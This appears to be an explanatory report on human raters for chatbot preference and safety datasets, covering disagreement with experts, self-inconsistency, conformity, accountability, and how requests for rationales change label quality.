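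The researchers then compared the remaining 104 raters with the trust and safety experts, who had given each conversation a single gold label. The raters' majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. The majority chose "safe" and the experts "unsafe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The majority also labelled unsafe two-fifths of the conversations that the experts had labelled unsafe.

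A project that used these expert labels as gold items would therefore have marked the majority view wrong about a third of the time.

Some of the gap seems to come from a difference in knowledge. Raters and experts cited policy violations at similar rates, but often for different conversations. The correlation between the two groups was 0.39 for these citations, compared with 0.66 for harmful content and 0.70 for political content. The experts presumably knew the policy better, so it makes sense to defer to them on policy violations.

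For sexist conversations, however, the share of raters who chose "unsafe" varied relatively little from one conversation to another but matched the experts' labels poorly. The researchers interpret this as consistent disagreement rather than confusion about ambiguous material. For conversations containing personal insults, by contrast, the raters' responses varied widely whether or not the experts had chosen "unsafe".

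Experts can side with a minority of raters. In one example, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. The experts labelled this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of White raters. At those rates, a random panel of three Black raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 80% of the time, and a panel of three White raters about 41% of the time. In a mostly White pool, a rater who chose "unsafe" would often be outvoted, but a check against the expert label would have supported that rating.

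Splits this clear were not typical of the dataset. Across all 350 conversations, chance-corrected agreement with the experts ranged only from 0.16 among White raters to 0.22 among Latine raters. The confidence intervals for different groups' correlations with the experts mostly overlapped, so these small differences may not be real.

Other research is similarly mixed. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, one study found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreements about hate speech well. Another found that race mattered but gender and education did not, and that people's social media use and opinions about toxic content greatly helped predict their labels. Sang and Stanton linked age and personality to 170 raters' labels, but their survey used only one hateful post and one neutral one, which is a weak basis for generalising.

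Dissent has patterns, but a rater's demographic group often predicts them poorly. A shared experience or opinion that bears on the item is likely to be more informative. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that, even with so many ratings, more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many of these answers express a belief. They looked at the datasets PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. They used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

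The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that differed only in wording.

Both averages need some care. PRISM's main results give an overall inconsistency rate of 20%, but an appendix that counts far more pairs gives about 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought four of those pairs differed enough in meaning to deserve different scores. Even on the three pairs they considered equivalent, where only the wording changed, about 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points.

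The finding that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm classifications rests on a different measure. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

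A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly selected prompts, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. The researchers then simulated five-rater panels and took the majority view of whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They drew some panels from all raters, some from the half with lower ratios and some from the half with higher ratios. "Removing the most inconsistent raters" therefore meant removing half of all raters.

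Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6% in the main text, but they suggest that removing either half changes some labels, so not every change is a correction.

Raters with higher ratios also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Removing one of two equal groups would move the overall average by only about half the gap between them, although the paper's abstract presents the full gap as the shift that filtering causes. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments push the data towards leniency.

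A high ratio may also reflect careful distinctions rather than instability, because different prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who thinks one question about privacy is harmless and another is dangerous will have a higher ratio than someone who scores both as dangerous. If this happens often, the filter removes a more permissive point of view along with the noise.

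The researchers also tested whether raters' traits predicted the ratio. Their PluriHarms model covered 97 raters and included race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological measures. All the effects were small, and none was statistically clear. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters.

Keeping every dissenting answer risks keeping some that even an attentive rater would reverse a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. These unstable votes also make up a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Suppose 80 of 100 raters have a stable preference, 72 for answer A and 8 for answer B, and the other 20 choose at random and split evenly. Then 10 of the 18 votes for B are random, compared with 10 of the 82 votes for A.

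This also weakens the case for simply removing dissenters. In this example, removing them would discard the eight people who really preferred B and keep ten random votes for A. The study did not test whether dissenters were less consistent than other raters, but inconsistency was common enough that many votes for the majority answer must be unstable too. Raters' traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a project can't avoid the problem by hiring from particular groups. For the same reason, a filter based on self-consistency is less likely to exclude mainly one group.

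### Three questions for a dissenting answer

A project needs more than the vote count to identify which dissenting judgments are worth keeping. It can check whether the rater makes the same judgment when shown the item again, whether similar raters make it too, and whether the task calls for that kind of judgment.

To check whether a rater's judgments persist, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in a different session. They recommend choosing the repeats at random, because raters who were shown again only the items on which they had disagreed with the majority would soon work out why. One repeat is weak evidence that a particular answer is stable, since someone choosing at random between two options will match their earlier choice half the time. The researchers therefore recommend at least 15–20 repeats to estimate how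 consistent a rater is.

Checking whether a dissent recurs requires more raters who share whatever background seems relevant, such as experience of a neighbourhood, a profession or a religion. If nobody else in the pool shares that background, the absence of a second dissenter is very weak evidence against the judgment.

These are the answers one would expect for each source of disagreement:

| Source | Does it persist? | Does it recur among similar raters? | Does the task ask for it? |
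|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Misread instruction | Usually | Yes, if they read it the same way | No |
| Ambiguous item | Sometimes | Yes, and among other raters too | Only if the project wants to record ambiguity |
| Knowledge others lack | Usually | Yes, if they share the knowledge | Yes, if there is a fact to get right |
| Difference in values | Usually | Yes, if they share the values | Only if the project wants raters' or the public's values |

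A project can't skip the third check, because a mistranslated instruction or a prejudice can pass the first two as easily as real expertise can. Sang and Stanton cite research which found that people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were more likely to invoke free speech when hate speech targeted Black people. That judgment may well be stable, and many people may share it. A survey of public opinion would have to count it, but a company applying its own hate speech policy would not have to.

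The rater who preferred the gentler answer about the father's driving might make the same choice a month later, and other people who have had that conversation with a parent might agree. But Coyne would let a company choose its chatbot's style. If the instructions are to prefer answers that begin with practical steps, the vote for B is an error and the reviewer should correct it. If they are to choose the answer the rater would rather receive, B is valid even if everyone else picks A.

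## Do people change their answers when they know they are in the minority?

Raters may give up a valid minority answer when they learn that the other raters disagree. Psychologists have studied this kind of conformity since the 1950s, mostly with questions much easier than choosing between two chatbot responses.

### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiment. A male college student joined a group of six to eight others, and each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were secretly working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer, and the student heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

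When Asch asked 123 students to match the lengths of lines after hearing a group give the wrong answer, they went along with the group 36.8% of the time. People who judge the lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group, while some did so on almost every round.

In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had decided the group must be right. Others said they had not wanted "to spoil your results", or had taken the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they needed to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask raters whether they feel pressure. Some of the students who held out also thought the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

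Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents raised the error rate little further. A lone dissenter in a three-rater project has two opponents, the same number as in the 13.6% condition.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 Asch-type line-judgment experiments from 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, or 25% in the experiments that used confederates and exactly the same lines as Asch. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It was generally higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group than on the individual. Most of the participants were students, who may not resemble a country's paid raters.

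The effect still appeared in 2021, when Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants at the University of Bern, each in a group with five confederates. Participants who were not paid for correct answers erred in 33% of the rounds in which the confederates were wrong. Almost nobody erred when the confederates were right.

The same study asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and the researchers randomly varied which answer the confederates gave. When the group wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group was against it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. If nobody contradicts a group on purpose, this gap is the share of people whose answer depended on the group's. Some of them would have agreed with the group anyway, so fewer than 38%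 gave up an opinion. The questions were fairly mild, and Franzen and Mader note that participants may rarely have thought about them.

### Two reasons to follow the others

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguish two kinds of influence. Informational influence is accepting what other people say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is going along with what other people expect, for example to avoid ridicule. A person under normative influence can give the group's answer without believing it.

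Informational influence can be quite sensible. When three equally reliable people work independently on a question with one right answer out of two, the one who disagrees with the others is probably wrong, as in the earlier example of lone answers, and should switch. Greater skill can reverse this. If the lone person gets such questions right 99% of the time and the others only 70%, the chance that the lone person is right is:

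(0.99 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.99 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.95

Switching would then be a mistake.

On a matter of taste, such as the question about the father's driving, the other raters' choices are some evidence of what other users would like, but not of which answer the dissenting rater would prefer.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences with 101 students, who judged lines both while looking at them and from memory. In some conditions, three confederates sat with the student. In the anonymous conditions, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights controlled by the experimenters appeared to show three other people's choices. The supposed majority was wrong on 24 rounds. Each condition had 11 to 15 students.

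| Condition | Average errors in the majority's direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first and then erased | 3.90 |
| Face to face, own answer written first and signed | 2.52 |
| Face to face, own answer written first, unsigned | 1.67 |
| Anonymous, own answer written first and signed | 1.38 |
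| Anonymous, own answer written first, unsigned | 1.37 |

Anonymity reduced errors only modestly when students had not written anything down. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people still treated the others' answers as information. But many students had not realised that the others couldn't identify them, so some normative influence probably remained in the anonymous condition.

The prize had a much larger effect. The experimenters told students that their group was competing with others for theatre tickets and that every member's mistakes would count against it. Errors more than doubled, even though the students had more reason to be accurate. Seven of the 15 students spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the group, which nobody did in the ordinary anonymous condition. Raters whose work a client accepts or rejects as a batch have a similar shared stake, although they can't follow one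 another's answers unless they see them.

Students made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers down first, even when they knew they could throw the paper away. The effect was weaker when they erased each answer after the round. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that a lasting written record made students feel that somebody might see their original answers.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Asch's students lost nothing by answering incorrectly, so Franzen and Mader paid about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct line judgment. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% with it, so a small payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it.

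Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people did eyewitness tasks alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by ranking in the top 12% for accuracy. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on the easy version of the tasks, but increased it on the hard version. Each of the four combinations of difficulty and payment had only about 22 people.

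Franzen and Mader also describe an online study by Bhanot and Williamson, in which 391 Mechanical Turk workers were given 60 multiple-choice trivia questions and shown the most popular answer to each. Payment for a correct answer varied at random between nothing and $3. Payment made workers more likely to choose the popular answer.

The two kinds of influence offer a plausible explanation. Money gives people a reason to care less about standing out and more about being right. That means trusting their own eyes on an easy question, but it can mean trusting other people on a hard one. If the popular answer to a trivia question is usually correct, choosing it is a good way to earn the money.

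Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on earlier findings that payment increases conformity. That seems too strong, because matching lines is a comparatively easy task, and Baron and colleagues also found lower conformity on easy tasks. The other evidence does not settle the question either. In a study by Fujita and Mori, conformity disappeared when individuals earned rewards for their own accuracy, but that condition had only ten participants.

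These experiments also paid people for matching an answer that the researchers knew was correct. A project with no independently known correct answer can only pay raters for matching a reviewer or one another, and such a bonus gives a dissenter no financial reason to keep their answer.

### Having an ally, and answering in private

In Asch's experiments, when one other person gave correct answers, students erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. Errors also fell, to 9%, in a variation where the other dissenter always chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice.

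If the ally joined the majority after six rounds, students who had successfully resisted the group until then began to yield about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

When five people rate each item, a rater in the minority of a 3–2 split has an ally but usually doesn't know it. If told only that their answer was unusual, that rater would feel as isolated as the lone dissenter in a 4–1 split.

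The evidence on whether privacy reduces conformity is less consistent. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports a variation in which the student arrived "late" and wrote down his answers while everybody else spoke. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and no student followed the group on its most extreme mistakes, but only 14 students took part. Bond and Smith found no clear difference in conformity when the majority would not learn the participant's answer, though only 14 of their 133 experiments met this condition.

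An answer can be hidden from the group but still visible to the person in charge. Of the 14 students who wrote their answers, 13 assumed that the experimenter would compare those answers with the majority's. Raters are in a similar position, since a reviewer can see their answers even if their colleagues never do.

### Showing online workers other people's answers

Online experiments are closer to annotation, because participants sit alone at a screen and see the majority's answer only as a label or a number. The effects on conformity can be smaller than Asch's, but they occur without anyone else in the room.

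In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The researchers generated and ordered the answers at random. One group of 586 workers saw only the answers and chose the top one 52% of the time. Another group of 587 saw the top answer falsely labeled as the most popular and chose it 59% of the time. The seven-point increase came from the label rather than the quality of the answer.

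The researchers fitted a simple model to these choices:

P(top answer chosen) = r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s]

Here r is the share of choices that workers make at random, and p is the probability that a worker who isn't guessing takes the top answer regardless of quality. The last term, s, is the probability that the worker's own estimate is closer to the top answer than to the other one. Since the order was random, s averages one half, and the formula simplifies to 1/2 + (1 − r)p/2. The observed rates imply that workers chose the top answer regardless of quality about 18% of the time when it had the label, compared with 4% when it did not.

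A pull of this size matters most when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose nobody guesses at random and 55% of workers would choose the lower answer on its merits. With p at 4%, the lower answer still wins, with about 53% of the votes. With p at 18%, the top answer wins with about 55%. If the next group of workers sees the top answer labeled as the most popular, the error can sustain itself. Burghardt and colleagues found the same instability in simulations when the difference in quality was small.

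Seeing other people's answers can also make people more accurate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collab*, had 90 people spend a week marking suspicious parts of videos, half of which were deepfakes (videos manipulated with AI). One group saw a summary of other participants' labels, another saw the individual labels, and a third saw none. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that rises when people flag more of the fakes and fewer of the real videos, were 0.883 with the summary, 0.849 with individual labels and 0.795 with none. The difference between the summary group and the group that saw no labels was statistically clear.

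Some of this gain may have come from participants marking more videos. Those who saw the summary marked about 191 each, while those who saw nothing marked about 62. The researchers treated unmarked videos as ones the participant had judged real, so marking more videos gave people more chances to catch fakes.

Among participants who saw the summary, the marked areas became smaller and overlapped more with earlier participants' areas as the week went on. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as careful agreement rather than blind conformity. Smaller areas suggest closer inspection, but copying small areas from others would produce the same pattern. Average confidence was 87% in this group and 93% among those who saw no labels, so seeing other answers may have made people more cautious as well as more accurate.

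### Suggestions from a model

Raters who check labels that a model has proposed can face a "majority" of one machine.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested how suggested labels affected 21 social science students. The students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or neutrally mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The last seven started with the same model, which was then trained further on each student's own labels.

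On 60 test tweets, students without suggestions matched the experts' label 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students with the fixed model and 83% for those with the changing model. Students with suggestions also agreed with each other more. Kappa was 0.48 without suggestions, 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the changing one.

These figures come from a test in which 97% of the fixed model's suggestions were correct, because the researchers took the test tweets from the same 200 they used for training. On tweets they held back while developing the model, its accuracy was only 68%. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often students would accept a wrong suggestion.

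The experts had a kappa of only 0.54 on the 200 tweets before they settled their differences. Students who saw the fixed model's suggestions agreed with one another considerably more on the test tweets than the experts had on the 200. Some of this agreement presumably came from learning the experts' definitions, but it could also hide real ambiguity.

Beck and colleagues also looked for signs that students became less critical over time and found none. Students accepted 73% of the fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and they corrected many of its mistakes. The researchers had excluded one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. This exclusion was a reasonable way to remove careless work, but it also removed the student who followed the model most closely.

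A steady acceptance rate is evidence against growing trust in the model, but suggestions could still have influenced students from the start. The fixed model's most common mistake was suggesting "comment", the neutral label, for unrelated tweets. Students who saw its suggestions used "comment" for 41.5% of their new tweets, compared with 34.6% among students who saw none. This difference would be expected if the suggestions biased students towards "comment". But the groups judged different tweets and had only seven students each. The experts also used "comment" often, so students may instead have learned from the suggestions to apply the category more broadly.

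According to Beck and colleagues, earlier studies with expert annotators found no measurable bias from suggestions, but Munir and colleagues' review found that data workers tend to confirm what a model proposes. Both could be true, because an expert with a clear standard and enough time can spot a bad suggestion more easily than a hurried worker with an ambiguous item.

### How much of this applies to raters?

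Most preference raters submit their first answer without seeing others' answers. HelpSteer3-Preference, for instance, collected its ratings independently. Asch's results therefore give little reason to think that conformity distorts these first answers, unless the interface displays a popular answer or a model's suggestion. Raters may still try to guess what a reviewer wants, but participants in these experiments could see or hear the majority's answer.

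The more relevant case is a message about an answer the rater has already submitted. Deutsch and Gerard's results are encouraging here because students who recorded their own answers first rarely gave them up. This suggests that a rater who has already chosen B for the driving question should resist pressure to change it more than Asch's students did.

Raters might also resist less than Asch's students did. Asch told his confederates not to argue with the student or look surprised, whereas the reviewer invites the rater to reconsider. The reviewer may also influence whether the rater gets more work, while Asch's students had no income at stake. Asking only the dissenter for a reason adds a separate kind of pressure, which none of the experiments described here included. The one-third error rate is therefore a poor estimate of what share of dissenting labels would change after the reviewer's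 message, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

Raters, like the subjects of conformity experiments, are probably easier to influence when the judgment is harder. In another of Asch's experiments, 18 students said whether one line was longer or shorter than another, after a group had given the wrong answer. They erred 57% of the time when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and 26% when they differed by three-quarters. Bond and Smith also found more conformity on ambiguous lines in American studies, though not clearly across all countries. Two competent chatbot answers are often harder to tell apart than Asch's lines. If one of them contains a subtle mistake, a rater who gives way to better-informed colleagues may improve the data.

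For questions of taste, the closest evidence comes from Franzen and Mader's study, where hearing the group's answer shifted what people said about political questions that had no correct answer. But participants spoke in front of the group, and the study did not test whether they had changed their minds or only their answers. Either way, a project that wants raters' own preferences loses information.

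The experiments were also much shorter than a rater's job. Asch found no clear change in how often students yielded across 36 consecutive rounds with a wrong majority, but Deutsch and Gerard found that the order of the tasks mattered. Students who began by judging lines from memory, which was harder, averaged 5.71 errors over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who had given way once found it easier to do so again. If that holds for raters, a new rater whose first few disputes concern difficult items could become more willing to give way on easy ones.

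## Does having to justify an answer improve it or push it toward the consensus?

The reviewer tells the third rater that the answer was unusual and asks for a reason. The conformity experiments mostly test the effect of learning that others disagree. Psychologists study the effect of having to give reasons as accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. Accountability can make people think more carefully, but it can also make them agree with whoever is asking or stick to what they have already said.

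### Three ways to respond

In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a model of when people respond in each of these ways. It assumes that people save mental effort where they can.

People who know their audience's view and have not yet taken a position can adopt that view. For example, a rater who has noticed that a reviewer likes numbered lists can pick the answer that has one and expect no questions. People who do not know the audience's view have to imagine objections from several directions, which makes them more critical of their own first thoughts. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. Once people have committed themselves, changing their minds would look weak, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering.

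*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the model on 325 people. Participants gave their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The researchers told one group that their answers would be anonymous and analysed by another institution. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

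In each group, some people wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and the rest rated the policies first. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal attitudes. Coders also scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, and someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how such considerations were related.

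| Expected audience | Attitude (thoughts first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Attitude (ratings first) | Complexity (ratings first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.48 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.36 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, attitudes moved 0.68 points towards a liberal audience and 0.44 points towards a conservative one. An audience with unknown views barely moved attitudes but raised the complexity of people's thinking from 1.56 to 2.05.

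People who gave their ratings first did not shift significantly towards either audience. The thoughts they wrote afterwards were simpler if they expected to justify themselves, although the difference was only borderline for a conservative audience. Committing to a position did not cause this by itself, because people who rated first and expected no audience reasoned about as complexly as those who wrote their thoughts first.

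The rise in complexity to 2.05 is modest on a seven-point scale, and it does not show that anyone's judgment improved, because complexity is different from accuracy and these questions had no correct answers. However, Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their views were less overconfident and more willing to revise a first impression. These effects are closer to the benefits an annotation project would want.

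The researchers had expected a shift in both orders, but people who gave their ratings first didn't move towards the audience's view. Prior commitment cannot explain this, because they already knew about the audience and had no earlier answer to protect. The researchers concluded that people moved towards an audience by imagining its point of view, which the ratings-first group had less opportunity to do. If that is right, a rater who stops to imagine the reviewer's reaction may be more likely to conform than one who answers at once.

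### What might a questioned rater do?

None of these participants was a rater questioned about a submitted label, so applying the results to that case is an inference.

Under this model, a rater who has already chosen B for the driving question can be expected to defend that choice, probably with one-sided reasons. A rater who skimmed the answers may also find it easy to produce reasons, so a reason given afterwards is weak evidence of how carefully the rater chose.

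The rater may defend the choice less stubbornly than the model suggests. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that bolstering is a response to being accountable for something one can't undo. The reviewer's message lets the rater undo the choice with one click. The 1989 participants also knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, whereas the rater finds out only after choosing.

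The rater's next comparison is different because they have not answered it yet and now have some idea of what the reviewer wants. Those are the conditions under which participants moved towards their audience. The questioned label might therefore stay the same while later labels move towards the consensus. Suppose a reviewer queries a rater's first 10 dissenting answers and the rater successfully defends them all. If the rater then goes along with the consensus on one in five of the next 200 comparisons where they would have dissented, 40 labels change. A project that counted only answers changed after a query would miss all 40.

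This drift should be strongest where the consensus is easy to guess. After one message about the driving question, a rater may conclude that lists are preferred and choose them whenever they appear. That message doesn't help the rater guess which of two medical answers contains a mistake. There, the rater is closer to facing an audience whose views are unknown, and may read more carefully instead. The same policy could therefore reduce differences in taste while improving answers about facts.

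Some of the drift might be reversible. Tetlock also told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone. A rater might still prefer the gentler answer but record that preference only on projects without a reviewer.

### Does asking for a reason add to being watched?

If raters conform because somebody can see their answers, no longer asking them for a reason will not help much. In *Justification and cooperation*, Xiao (2012) used a game to separate the effect of being observed from the effect of having to give a reason. A computer chose how to divide a sum between two anonymous players, for example $7 each. Only the first player saw the division. That player then reported it to the second, and the report determined what each was paid. The first player could earn the most by falsely reporting a split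 of $10 and $2.

The players knew that outsiders would see both the true division and the report. Some also had to explain their decision to an outsider. Most of those who did not have to explain took the extra money. Those who had to explain were significantly less likely to take it when doing so was clearly unacceptable, even though they faced no penalty. Xiao (2017), in *Justification and conformity*, likewise found that people's choices were closer to what they believed the audience wanted when they had to explain them than when they were only observed.

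That is a good result in a game about honesty, but for raters it suggests that even a friendly request for reasons, with no threat, could have some effect. However, the players were choosing between their own interests and a norm they probably accepted, while a rater who prefers B has no such temptation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that asking for reasons can change behaviour than of how strongly it would affect raters.

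### When does accountability help?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on these questions, including whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. Tetlock's summary to Beck was that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. A rater who is queried about a submitted label has to justify a decision already made, and can often tell roughly what the reviewer thinks.

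Accountability had mixed effects in the earlier experiments that Xiao summarizes. Accountability to an audience with unknown views reduced overconfidence and made people less sensitive to the order in which they received information. In other studies, accountability strengthened people's preference for compromise options. On a rating scale, a rater who thinks B is much better, but expects to be asked about it, might call it only slightly better. The rating would still favor B, but it would count for less in any project that uses the strength of preferences.

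Evidence from workplace tasks also gives some reason for concern. *Do the Right Thing* had advertising professionals take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to. Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to flawed performance evaluations, which resemble rating in that one person scores another's work.

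Having to explain a decision to someone whose view is known can reduce conformity when people are focused on accuracy. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) prompted some participants to focus on getting along with others and some to focus on being accurate. All of them then learned that another member of their group favoured a poor solution to a business problem, and made their own decision. Some expected to explain that decision to the group member. Participants who were focused on accuracy and expected to explain themselves stayed independent and made better decisions than the rest. Those who were focused on accuracy but did not expect to explain themselves still conformed.

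Having to give reasons can help a dissenter, as long as the dissenter thinks the job is to be right. A project can tell its raters to aim for accuracy, but they may not adopt that goal if they learn that the project measures accuracy by agreement with the majority.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Organisations can hold people accountable for how they reached an answer (process accountability) or for whether the answer was right (outcome accountability). Questioning only dissenters is an odd mix of the two, because raters have to explain their reasoning only if their answer differs from the consensus.

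In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) find that laboratory research mostly favours process accountability, which has led to better-calibrated probability estimates and more thorough searches for information. But they doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to find an approach that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually know, and can protect themselves by following the approved procedure even when it is a poor one. A rater working from a long manual might similarly choose the answer easiest to defend by citing a rule.

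A much longer experiment supports outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions about events such as missile tests and the spread of Ebola. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be judged on how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting, on accuracy, on both or on neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively and improved the accuracy of people who read it.

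Events eventually settle which forecasters were right, a check that most preference rating lacks. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, argue that this lets outcome accountability encourage dissent. An analyst who takes an unpopular position may suffer in the short run but gets credit if events bear it out. They also report the opposing argument, that analysts judged on events beyond their control may herd towards the consensus because their managers can't fire everyone.

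Raters scored by their agreement with the majority have no later event to prove them right, as forecasters do. Scoring raters on gold items, which have preset answers, is closer to how forecasters are scored, but only when those answers are right and do not come from the same consensus.

### Asking every rater for a reason

Rationale experiments test accountability on work much closer to preference rating. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search topic. One version of the task asked only for a judgment, while another also required workers to copy two or three sentences from the page to support whichever judgment they gave. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the experiment, in which five workers judged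 each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared the answers with existing labels from TREC, a US programme for evaluating search systems.

| Measure (relevant or not relevant) | Judgment only | Judgment with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers' majority | 84% | 92% |
| Kappa between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

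The researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating these figures, so the gain came from asking for reasons, even if no one read them. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the request made workers think more carefully, and that inventing a plausible excerpt took at least as much effort as doing the task honestly, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Agreement also rose, although workers had no majority answer to copy. They knew about the request before answering and did not know which answer the researchers wanted, which are roughly the conditions under which Tetlock's model predicts more careful thinking.

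The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the reported figures seem inconsistent. A kappa of 0.61 implies that two workers agreed at least 80% of the time. With that much agreement, a majority vote of five could raise accuracy by only about 13 points, but the reported rise for judgments without excerpts is 19. The researchers took the majority vote on a four-point scale before reducing it to two categories, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Workers who gave excerpts did better on every measure, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

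The finding that supplying excerpts added little time applies to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took longer, and experienced workers sped up more slowly when they had to supply excerpts. Both versions paid five cents per judgment, so some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked like more work. Kutlu and colleagues found that experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both versions, which is some evidence against a large difference in who took part. They also cite an earlier study in which marking rationales doubled the time that trusted annotators needed.

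Other ways of asking for reasons have worked less well. Kutlu and colleagues report that justifications alone did not improve accuracy in the older design, where workers justified their answers on disputed items. The system that showed workers a counterargument raised accuracy, but spending the same money on additional labels raised it more. Both designs used free-form reasons, as HelpSteer3-Preference later did, and these are harder to check than an excerpt.

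Having a second worker read the excerpts brought further gains. In a third version of the task, this worker saw the first worker's judgment and excerpt and could change the judgment. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. They reviewed ordinary and unusual judgments alike, so the result supports letting reviewers see the reasons for a judgment, but not singling out dissenters for review.

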